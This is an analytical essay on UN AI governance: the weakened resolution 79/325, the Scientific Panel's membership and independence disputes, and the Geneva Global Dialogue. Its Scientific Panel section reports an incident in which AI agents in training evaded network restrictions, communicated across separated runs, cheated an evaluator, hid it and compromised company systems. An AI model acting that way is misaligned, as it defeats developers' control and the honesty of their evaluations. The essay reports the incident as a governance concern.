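| Capacity network | Support for partnerships and existing programmes | Encouragement to UN agencies to help within their budgets | Weakened to voluntary help |
| Global fund | Request for a study of voluntary financing | No fund | Weakened to a study |
| Data framework | Working group on data governance | Open data as a topic for the dialogue | Weakened to talks |
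| AI office in the Secretariat | Request for a proposal for a digital office | Staff support from existing resources | Set up separately, with a wider remit |

Governments were much more willing to create institutions that study and discuss AI than to commit to anything that would provide compute, data or money.

### What happened to the criticism of companies

The advisers argued that AI is concentrating power and wealth globally, and that the concentration of decision-making in the industry "cannot be justified". They hoped that giving more people the means to develop and test models would reduce the disproportionate power of a handful of technology companies.

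Little of this reached the governments' texts, and McNeil finds such concerns largely absent from the Compact. One of its general principles calls for tackling concentrations of technological capacity and market power in the digital economy, but the AI section does not take this up. Negotiators also cut a phrase from the June draft about uncoordinated data rules contributing to "asymmetric concentrations of data and capacities to use it". The British rights organisation Global Partners Digital, in its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), had asked governments to recognise that dominant companies can harm human rights by leaving people fewer choices about how they get information and express themselves.

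The two resolutions of 2024 had at least mentioned fair competition in the AI market, but resolution 79/325 does not address who controls AI. It mentions companies only as participants in the dialogue and as possible donors. Governments wrote instead about "divides", a word that draws attention to the people who lack AI and away from those who control it.

This loss matters less because the advisers had proposed almost nothing that would limit companies' power. They left competition law to national and regional authorities and wanted companies to donate to the global fund and sit on its board. If governments had adopted the whole report, the UN would have described corporate power more honestly but would still have had no means of reducing it.

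### How consensus weakens a text

A majority of states in the General Assembly could have passed a stronger resolution in 2025, but negotiators preferred consensus, in which the Assembly adopts a text without a vote because no state objects strongly enough to demand one. An Assembly resolution on AI cannot force a state to cooperate, so it is more useful if the states that have the chips and the AI companies have accepted it.

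The drawback of consensus is that the least willing government has the most influence. Suppose five governments are discussing the yearly budget of a new body, and the most they will accept is nothing, $5 million, $10 million, $20 million and $50 million. By majority vote they can agree on $10 million, because three of the five accept it. If they need consensus, the body gets nothing unless the others can offer the most reluctant government something it wants.

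The drafts of resolution 79/325 show this kind of bargaining. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and issued five drafts between 19 March and 17 July 2025, according to the timetable on the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). The changes between drafts are easy to follow, but the drafts do not record which government asked for each one, so the motives are often guesswork.

Negotiators tightened the limit to non-military AI in three steps. The UN (2025) draft of 4 June only described the Compact's commitments as non-military. In the UN (2025) draft of 24 June, negotiators applied the limit to the resolution itself, in wording close to China's 2024 resolution. By 17 July, in the UN (2025) fourth revision, they had extended it to everything the panel and the dialogue do, and this version became final. Global Partners Digital warned in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the limit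 could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that analyses satellite images of crops can also identify military targets, but the panel may now have to consider only its agricultural use.

**Control of the panel.** The first draft gave the panel two committees, one of 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General and one of 40 members elected by the General Assembly. The May draft replaced these with a single panel of 40. An independent committee would have chosen its members, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by a civil-society alliance. A new "Plenary on AI", a permanent branch of the General Assembly, would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work. Three weeks later, the selection committee and the plenary were both gone. The Secretary-General would now propose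 40 names for the Assembly to appoint, and the panel's yearly report had to be "non-prescriptive", meaning it could describe problems but not tell governments what to do.

The negotiators kept changing their minds about what the dialogue could produce. In May they planned a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt. The planned declaration became a chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact, then a separate resolution, then a negotiated declaration again. Under the final text, the chairs of the second dialogue will only consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, to inform the review.

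Under the first draft, the Secretary-General would have set up a secretariat for the two bodies, drawing on three named parts of the UN system. From June onwards, the text required him to provide "appropriate" support "within existing resources", which ruled out new money from the regular budget. The resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, including by funding travel for participants from developing countries. Delegates from poor countries may therefore need funding from donors whose power is under discussion, though donors must disclose their contributions publicly.

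Some groups outside government also asked for a weaker text. In its comments on the first draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked that the panel summarise existing research rather than do its own, and the final resolution has it do so. It also questioned a clause on "model biases", which later drafts left out. It welcomed a non-binding dialogue because participants could then exchange experience and avoid arguing over wording. Global Partners Digital also opposed outcomes negotiated purely by states, but because it feared they would shut out civil society. Nothing shows that either group's comments caused the changes.

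Developing countries also applied pressure. Global Partners Digital reported on 17 June that the G77, a bloc of some 130 developing countries, and China would not support the draft then under negotiation. They wanted more help for developing countries and a stronger role for states. A week later, the draft's mention of "capacity gaps" had been expanded into a clause on access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing, and a new paragraph provided for UN agencies to offer tailored assistance. Poorer states had apparently won these changes by threatening to block consensus, as a powerful state might.

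Their gains required little from everyone else, however. The agencies must provide their help within their existing budgets. The clause on computing skills repeats the Compact almost word for word, and much of the paragraph on agencies comes from China's 2024 resolution. Diplomats like to reuse language that all governments have already accepted, because nobody has to defend it again at home. This makes agreement faster, but each new text tends to start from the compromises of the last one.

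Some provisions became stronger. The early June draft only encouraged candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest, but the final text requires them to. Governments also agreed that no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The United States can therefore hold at most 5% of the seats, far below its share of notable AI models.

### The case for accepting a weak text

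The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents this as a sign of broad international support in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2025), the outside analysts Mishra and Manger call the resolution a timely and substantive step at a time when governments rarely agree.

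Defenders of the weak text argue that a demand for enforcement powers or a large budget could have left the UN with nothing. Close observers had feared until late in the talks that even the Global Digital Compact would fail, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*. The weak text produced two working institutions in less than a year. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, and the first dialogue took place in Geneva the same month.

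Governments can also expand an existing institution, which is usually easier than founding a new one. The Advisory Body was temporary and finished its work with its report, but the panel will publish every year, and its findings will feed into the 2027 review of the Compact. Governments could use that review to give the panel more staff or the dialogue a firmer outcome. Countries that had joined none of the earlier initiatives now also have a forum they helped to design.

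But the Assembly could use the review to shrink the two bodies as easily as to enlarge them. Under the resolution, it "may" decide whether to continue their terms, and the governments that kept those terms narrow in 2025 will take part again. Adoption without a vote also shows only that no government objected strongly enough to ask for one, and a government can let a text pass and then ignore the institution it creates.

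The defence is most convincing for the panel and the dialogue. A scientific report is more useful if rival governments accept it as a common starting point, and a global discussion needs nearly everyone present. The defence is less convincing for the fund, because a dozen rich governments could start a voluntary fund without asking the other 181. Its supporters instead negotiated it among all 193 states, which gave a say to governments that were never going to pay for it.

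## The Scientific Panel: sharing knowledge about AI

A health ministry that wants to know whether a frontier model gives safe advice can read the developer's test results, pay an outside expert or run its own tests. But developers choose which results to publish. Most governments lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves, as the United Nations panel's preliminary report confirms.

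This ignorance gives developers power over their customers and regulators. Suppose a company reports that its model gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 answers, but the true rate in the local language is once in 100. A clinic network that asks 50,000 questions a year would expect five dangerous answers and get 500. A regulator without its own tests would have approved the service based on the wrong figure.

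At a General Assembly briefing in June 2026, Morocco's representative said that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it. Uganda's said that developing countries lack even the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems (UN, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The Scientific Panel is meant to give every government the same independent account of AI at the same time. Governments need something like this account to use whatever decision power they have, although it does not itself give them that power.

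### Forty members from 2,600 candidates

According to the *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join during an open call in September and October 2025. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. He then proposed 40 of them, about one applicant in 65, taking into account expertise, discipline, region, gender and governments' nominations. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers, and must disclose any potential conflicts of interest.

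The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each and no other country has more than one. Eight members come from African countries. In March 2026 the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

A regionally balanced panel can still be unbalanced between industry and everyone else. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names two members with such jobs, Joelle Barral, a French director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. Tadesse therefore counts towards both Africa's share of the seats and the industry's.

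A civil-society coalition wanted to keep industry-backed candidates off the panel and limit companies to a consultative role, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. This would have removed an obvious conflict of interest, but also some of the few people who know from their own work how large companies build and test AI.

### The vote of February 2026

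The General Assembly appointed all 40 candidates on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2 (UN, 2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The United States let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote, but less than six months later its representative asked for a recorded vote, citing sovereignty. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Since the panel cannot regulate anything, the objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel might lead to.

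Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The UN summary of the meeting records no reasons from Paraguay or Tunisia. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

The Assembly has power over its own bodies, so a majority could appoint the panel, including two Americans, against the wishes of the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. But the defeat did the United States very little harm, because the panel cannot require anything of American companies.

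### Money and staff

The Assembly had given the panel no new money, so a South African journalist asked at a UN press conference how an organisation that was running out of cash would support it. Guterres replied that he was sure a purpose of global interest would attract funding. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology industry, have since contributed. In June, Bengio told the Assembly that an April meeting in Madrid had been vital to the first report, and asked governments to pay for more such meetings.

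The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments had not wanted to leave this job to the digital office. UN agencies compete for mandates and donations, and governments hoped to draw on a wider group of them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the secretariat provides logistical and other support on request but does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

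### The first report and the first brief

The members wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half. They divided into seven working groups, on subjects ranging from AI science to child safety, and any member could attend any group's meetings and read its drafts. The report came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened. Besides its figures on the concentration of AI, it warns that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good rules but may get it too late to act.

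The panel also struggles to keep its own reports current. At a UN briefing on the day the report came out, Ressa cited Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions on which the best AI score had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. She added that the report's figures ran only to May, which already felt like a while ago in this field.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses thematic briefs to respond faster. The first, published on 21 September, examined a security breach at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. They communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it and compromised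 parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons from this incident. The first was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The second, which the panel considered more serious, was that current training can give agents goals that conflict with what their developers intended, a problem known as misalignment. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

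Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that further briefs will cover the environment, child safety and how well existing governance instruments work. None of these three topics is mainly about who controls AI. The first full report is due in 2027 and will inform the second Global Dialogue.

### Relevant to policy, but not prescriptive

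The panel may not prescribe policy. It could report that most governments cannot test frontier models, and it could compare the evidence for shared testing centres with the evidence for compulsory disclosure by companies, but it could not recommend either.

Anthropic's Fable 5 had only just come back online after the American order when a journalist at the July briefing asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that governments in Washington, Beijing and Manila could all use the report because it did not prescribe anything.

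Much of the disadvantage of the rule falls on developing countries. At the June briefing, the G77 and China asked what concrete recommendations the panel was considering on access to technology and infrastructure. Uganda asked the panel to investigate ways of sharing profits. The panel can give these countries facts to use in negotiations, but it cannot endorse their demands.

It is also hard to describe options without favouring some of them. McNeil reads the preliminary report as proposing a UN-facilitated fund for AI, although the co-chairs say it recommends nothing. Even a neutral list has some influence, because a busy official is unlikely to choose an option it omits.

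### No right to see what companies know

The panel is confined to existing research and has no right to demand data from a company, question its staff or inspect a model. For the September brief, it relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The panel probably could not have written the brief if the companies had kept the breach quiet.

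The panel can therefore spread published knowledge more evenly, but it cannot make companies publish more. This is still useful to a ministry with two or three AI specialists, who could never read and compare all the research. It helps least with questions on which companies have the most to hide, such as how often an unreleased model has evaded its developer's controls. Military AI is also outside the panel's mandate, although Bengio said that the panel does cover criminal and terrorist uses of the same technology.

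### Comparison with the climate panel

The obvious precedent for the Scientific Panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessments governments use in climate negotiations. Both bodies rely on existing research and have no power to compel anyone. But scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, whereas much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to their developers.

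Governments also have very different roles in the two panels. The table draws on Oweke's comparison and on *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026).

| | Climate panel | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | Governments help to define them | The members, within a broad mandate |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The members |
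| Time for a full assessment | Six to seven years | One year |
| Who writes the rules of procedure | A plenary of all member states | The panel itself |
| Members' interests | Confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews | Compulsory disclosure, but no declarations in the July report |

Line-by-line approval lets a government weaken findings it dislikes, much as consensus lets it weaken a resolution, but it also makes it harder for governments to dismiss the approved findings later. Without line-by-line approval, the AI panel avoids this interference but loses that commitment. It can also work much faster. On the climate panel's timetable, an assessment that began in February 2026 would appear in 2032 or 2033.

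The negotiators could have chosen a compromise. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested an advisory council that could amend and approve the annual report by a two-thirds majority and add dissenting opinions in footnotes. According to Oweke, developing countries also wanted governments to have some link to the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating its experts. Wealthier countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Excluding governments protects the science, but it also reduces the influence of states that have a vote at the UN but few AI researchers.

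### The dispute over independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent, because outsiders had no way to check. They did not accuse any member of bias or say that anyone had captured the panel.

The report named its four donors but not how much each gave or on what conditions, and it contained no declarations of members' interests. It noted that members might not endorse every point of the broad consensus it presented, but did not show where they disagreed. It warned that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Tucker and colleagues also questioned why frontier AI and catastrophic risk received more attention than the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. This emphasis matched the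 research interests of some prominent members, and the panel had not explained how it ranked its topics.

A Tech Policy Press article co-written by Dignum calls for the panel to publish its methods, records of its deliberations and competing views. It also calls for itemised declarations of interests, a committee that can make members step aside, pooled funding and a firewall between the scientists and the UN's digital office. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, so at least the demand for declarations is practical. The article discloses that Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

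The co-chairs had answered similar questions before the article appeared. At the June briefing, the European Union asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest when many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national institutes. Ressa pointed to the members' diversity, their service in a personal capacity and their continuing contact with every region. She also said any member could challenge wording or register dissent, which "stays visible". She acknowledged the pull of governments and of an industry-funded field, but said the panel had "held the line".

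This answer is reasonable about interference by governments, especially as the United Nations report states that the members had full discretion over its content, but it is weak about industry. Neither co-chair described a rule for when a member with a conflict of interest must step aside. Other members may be able to see the dissent that Ressa mentioned, but readers of the July report cannot see who disagreed or why. Publishing the declarations would take little effort and resolve part of the dispute.

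### Can scientists be neutral about distribution?

McNeil's objection would apply even if every member were completely independent. He argues that questions about how countries should build computing capacity, attract investment and govern AI are political, so a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" cannot make the answers neutral. Someone has to decide what counts as a benefit or a risk, and which remedies deserve attention.

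Before his article appeared, the co-chairs had said that the panel supplies facts and leaves the choices to governments. Ressa told reporters that the report documents the concentration of power and sets out the available policy tools, but does not recommend what governments should do about it. Bengio added that scholars and politicians outside the panel were already making recommendations.

The distinction works well for individual findings. America's share of compute can be measured, and Chinese and American officials can accept the same figure while disagreeing about whether it is too high. The distinction works less well for the choice of subjects, which no experiment can settle. When the Assembly appointed the panel, China asked it to treat capacity-building as a core issue. In June Britain preferred a focus on scientific expertise and testing methods "rather than infrastructure alone".

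The September brief revived the controversy over the choice of subject. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model and paid too little attention to legal liability. The criticism is partly unfair, since the panel mentioned neglected cybersecurity and attributed the agents' behaviour to companies' choices about training and deployment. The two explanations are also compatible, because a company can fail to align a system and also be careless in containing it.

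But the emphasis affects who can respond. If misalignment is the main problem, much of the work falls to researchers with access to frontier models, most of whom work for the leading developers. Liability, by contrast, is a matter for legislators and courts, which every country has.

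## The Global Dialogue: who speaks and who decides

The Scientific Panel is not allowed to recommend remedies, so governments have to argue about them elsewhere. The UN's forum for this is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every member state can take part on equal terms, and companies, universities and civil society can attend and speak. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), developing countries have "full standing to shape outcomes". The main outcome was an 18-page summary by two diplomats, published two months later.

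### What the submissions asked for

Under the resolution of the UN General Assembly (2025), the Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. For 2026 she chose Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They grouped the resolution's seven topics into four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the AI divide, safety and the compatibility of national rules, and human rights. Governments and outside organisations could apply to co-chair the discussion of a theme, according to the United Nations.

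Consultations began in January 2026, online and in several regions, and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group.

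The split makes it hard for anyone to claim to speak for "the Global South". Governments of developing countries have good reasons to put capacity first, since a ministry without engineers cannot enforce a safety rule. But organisations from the same countries may want something else. The Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, wrote in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that a critical outcome would be agreed "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should allow. Some of the governments asking for more AI might cross those lines. ITU published the rankings by type of respondent, not by region, so it is unclear whether, for example, African civil society as a whole sided with African governments or with civil society elsewhere.

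"Civil society" is no more united. Another coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum, asked in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) for "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, best known from climate negotiations, every state shares the duty to act, but those that contributed most to the problem and are able to do more carry more of the burden. This demand is much closer than a list of prohibitions to what developing countries' governments want. A negotiator could support both, but would probably have to give up one to win the other.

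The rankings also reflect only the people and organisations that chose to respond, so they are not a poll. The total includes submissions from individuals as well as from governments and large coalitions. "Safety" probably meant different things to different respondents. A computer scientist may have been thinking of systems that escape human control, while a women's group may have been thinking of fake sexual images.

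Some of the industry's demands concerned its own status. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association in Washington, asked in its submission for companies to take part "on equal footing with governments". Governments have never offered companies this at the UN, where only governments vote.

### Two days in Geneva

eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) shows how the co-chairs divided the time. On the first morning, after the opening ceremony, the Scientific Panel presented its report for an hour. Governments then had two hours for statements and other participants had one. The discussions on AI's opportunities and on the AI divide took place at the same time that afternoon, as did those on safety and on human rights the next morning. A government that sent only one AI specialist therefore had to miss half of the thematic discussions.

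The second afternoon had another hour and a half of government statements, followed by a plenary in which ministers alternated with other speakers. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows the range of speeches. Chile's science minister promoted her country's renewable energy as a reason to build data centres there. The head of Current AI, a non-profit, described a public chatbot made from open-source parts. Russia's deputy digital minister complained that the makers of chips and models restrict who can use them, and offered Russian models to other countries.

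Few of these speakers replied to one another. The session ran over time, and the organisers asked participants to clear the building quickly for the next event. López said she wished there had been more time to hear everyone.

The meeting did produce some practical results. A Senegalese researcher announced that a voluntary network of AI training centres, proposed by the UN's Advisory Body, was about to start work. UN agencies presented an expanded catalogue of their existing capacity-building projects, listing 623 from 66 UN organisations. Only 87 involve more than one organisation. The catalogue should help ministries find courses and fellowships, but it doesn't fund new ones.

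On the opening day, a journalist asked whether the dialogue would produce a joint statement. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, López answered that it would produce the co-chairs' summary and a voluntary online hub where governments and organisations could list their existing projects, but no negotiated text.

### Four kinds of participation

An organisation may be able to attend but not speak, and even if it speaks, it may not affect what anyone writes or decides. The four columns below therefore treat attending, speaking, writing and deciding separately.

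| | Attendance | Plenary speaking time | Influence on the summary | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 163 delegations, with over 60 ministers | 3.5 hours of their own, and a share of 1.5 mixed hours | Submissions and statements; two ambassadors wrote the text | None at the dialogue; one each in the General Assembly |
| Companies | Open to those with accreditation | A share of 1 hour with all other non-state groups, and of the mixed session | Submissions and statements | None |
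| Civil society | Open to those with accreditation, money and visas | As for companies | Submissions and statements | None |

The co-chairs' summary counts more than 3,000 participants and more than 1,000 organisations besides the 163 delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At the closing ceremony, Tammsaar had spoken of more than 4,200 registered participants, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) mentions 2,200. Some of those who registered presumably did not attend. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, but with 163 delegations present, 30 states seem to have sent nobody.

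Attendance was still far broader than at any earlier global discussion of AI governance. According to eTrade for all, UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), the UN's trade agency, reported in 2025 that 118 countries were absent from such discussions, though it may have taken this figure from the Advisory Body. If those countries had taken part in none of them, only 75 of the UN's 193 member states had taken part in any. Even if all 75 came to Geneva, at least 88 of the 163 delegations came from countries that had been absent before.

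However, the two figures measure different things, because countries joined the earlier initiatives by signing a declaration or accepting a set of principles, while in Geneva they only had to attend.

If all 163 delegations had spoken in the government plenaries, each would have had 77 seconds. A thousand organisations sharing the one hour set aside for non-state speakers would have had less than four seconds each. Organisations could also ask to speak in the thematic discussions if they signed up in advance. The programme therefore favoured states, but a small country still would not have had time to make a detailed argument.

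**Influence on the text.** The summary came out on 8 September. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them needs sustained investment.
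- Human rights, and above all the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to cooperate.

Two of the four areas of agreement cover capacity, the top priority for governments. Safety in general, which most other groups had ranked first, is not a separate area, although the four do cover protecting children. Five civil society coalitions had asked for much more in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published five weeks before the summary. They wanted a precautionary approach as the starting point for all AI development and a list of uses that warrant a ban or moratorium, including mass biometric surveillance and social scoring, but the four areas contain neither.

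The co-chairs did not need anyone's approval for their text, so they could have gone further. But they were looking for points on which participants agreed, and a government that scans crowds with facial recognition would not have agreed to ban it. A summary of common ground is therefore likely to leave out the same subjects that states would remove from a negotiated text. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which of the more than 1,500 submissions influenced the text, because two people weighed them.

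Nobody votes at the dialogue. López told reporters that member states would decide on "common understandings" in 2027, using the summary and the panel's report as a basis.

At the same press conference, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, gave an example of governments using real decision-making power outside the dialogue. Grok, an AI chatbot, had let users make images that undressed women and girls. She said India refused to accept this in its market and the feature soon disappeared. The company might not have responded to the same threat from a country as small as Saint Kitts and Nevis.

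### Presidents and chief executives on one commission

The leading AI companies need the dialogue less than any other participant, because they can reach heads of government directly. In June 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies had a working lunch with G7 leaders. On 2 July, four days before the dialogue opened, a new body made this kind of contact permanent.

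Rwanda's president Paul Kagame, Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff and ITU's head Doreen Bogdan-Martin launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members. Its members include heads of UN agencies and heads of state and government from countries such as Estonia, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo. The executives include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues mention no trade union or rights group among the members.

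The commission met for the first time on 8 July and made the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority. Its model is the Broadband Commission, which ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010 to promote internet access through non-binding reports and targets.

Kagame now sits on a commission with an executive of the company that supplies AI to his health ministry and the head of the company that designs most AI chips. For Rwanda, this may well be worth more than a speech in Geneva, because he might persuade them to put a data centre in Kigali or to improve their models' Kinyarwanda, neither of which a speech could have won.

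But he will get only what the companies agree to. Their executives answer to shareholders and can leave the commission when they like. Most governments have no seat on it and would have to hope that its members ask for things that help everyone. The commission gives companies the equal footing that CCIA asked for and places no duties on them in return.

### Employers and workers with votes

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency founded in 1919, seats non-state groups very differently. Each member state sends four delegates to the ILO's yearly conference: two from the government, one from the country's employers and one from its workers. All four vote individually, and the employers' and workers' delegates often vote against their own government.

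The conference adopts international labour conventions by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. If everyone votes, governments have half of the votes, and employers and workers a quarter each. Governments and workers together have three quarters, enough to pass a convention over the employers' united opposition. Employers and workers have only half, so they cannot pass one without governments. To block a convention, the employers need more than a third of all votes, so they must win about one government vote in six. Each group therefore has a reason to bargain with the others before the vote.

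The ILO's constitution also limits a government's control over the non-state delegates. The government must choose them in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. Others can challenge the choice, and the conference can refuse to admit a delegate by a two-thirds vote. If a government names only a workers' delegate or only an employers' delegate, that delegate may speak but not vote.

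These rules led to a court case almost immediately. In 1921 the Dutch government chose a candidate supported by three smaller trade union federations over the candidate of the country's largest federation. In 1922 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled, in its first advisory opinion, that this was lawful because the three federations together had more members.

A convention adopted by vote at the ILO binds only the countries that ratify it, though every member has to put it before its parliament or other competent authority, usually within a year. The United States has ratified 14 of the more than 190 conventions.

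### Could AI governance copy the ILO?

The procedure would be easy enough to copy. An AI organisation with all 193 UN members could have 772 delegates: two from each government, one from each country's AI companies and one from its civil society. It would need a treaty to give its decisions legal force, but the UN could set up an advisory version without one. Governments already nominate eight of the 16 members of the UN's Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, and Indigenous organisations nominate the other eight.

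Choosing the company delegates would be much harder, because nearly every country has employers but few have companies that train frontier models. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and under the ILO's rules they would have to share one of the 193 company votes with OpenAI, Anthropic and every other American developer. Most other company delegates would come from banks, telephone operators and start-ups that buy AI. They would probably vote for cheaper access and fewer restrictions by suppliers, so the arrangement would move decision-making power away from the leading companies. Those companies would then have a strong reason to stay away and deal with governments elsewhere.

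Giving the largest AI developers votes in proportion to their compute or revenue would keep them involved, but it would also write the existing concentration of power into the rules. The ILO's 56-member governing body offers a possible compromise. It reserves ten of its 28 government seats for the states "of chief industrial importance". An AI organisation could likewise guarantee the largest developers a few seats on its board while giving every country an equal vote in its conference.

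Who would choose the delegates for civil society? Trade unions have members who pay dues and elect leaders, which is why the judges in 1922 could compare them. Most organisations that work on AI have staff and donors instead. Patients, schoolchildren, artists and people who label training data do not belong to any one organisation that could send a delegate for all of them. If governments chose, some would pick groups that never criticise them. If the organisations chose among themselves, those that could afford to fly to Geneva would have an advantage.

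Another proposal avoids the problem by consulting citizens directly. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a "Citizens' Track" that campaigners presented at a meeting in Geneva on 8 July. Hundreds of local assemblies would discuss AI and feed their views into the dialogue through fixed "docking points". This would reach people whom no organisation represents, but the assemblies would have no vote, and somebody would still have to summarise their conclusions.

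The ILO also works because its two non-state groups have power outside its meetings. Employers can withhold investment and workers can strike, so governments have long had reasons to want agreements that both accept. AI companies can withhold their models, but rights groups have no comparable leverage. A vote might therefore matter more to civil society than to anyone else, though states and companies would have less reason to grant it.

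A full copy of the ILO's model is therefore unlikely, but two of its rules would be useful even in a forum without votes. The first would require governments to consult representative organisations before naming non-state speakers, and the second would give those organisations a right to challenge the choice. The ILO itself could set standards for AI at work, where unions and employers already exist, without a new institution.

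### What participants thought of it

Many participants were pleased that the dialogue had happened at all. The five coalitions praised the co-chairs' commitment to including different groups and called the meeting an important start. At a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised in late July, several experts were optimistic, and more than one considered the Geneva meeting the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape global AI governance. More than 500 of the written submissions had included a request for the process to continue after July.

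Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, credit the organisers with asking participants whether the dialogue was needed and what it could add to existing meetings. Grassroots groups had for years been raising subjects such as the concentration of power in a few companies, and Aneja and Gupta think the dialogue brought these subjects before a high-level meeting of governments.

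The coalitions complained mostly about access. They wrote that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part and that non-state participants had few chances to talk with governments directly. They asked for help with visas, especially for people from the Global South. They also asked the secretariat to tell speakers when they were on the list and to stop changing panels at short notice, which suggests that some had come to Geneva without knowing whether they would speak.

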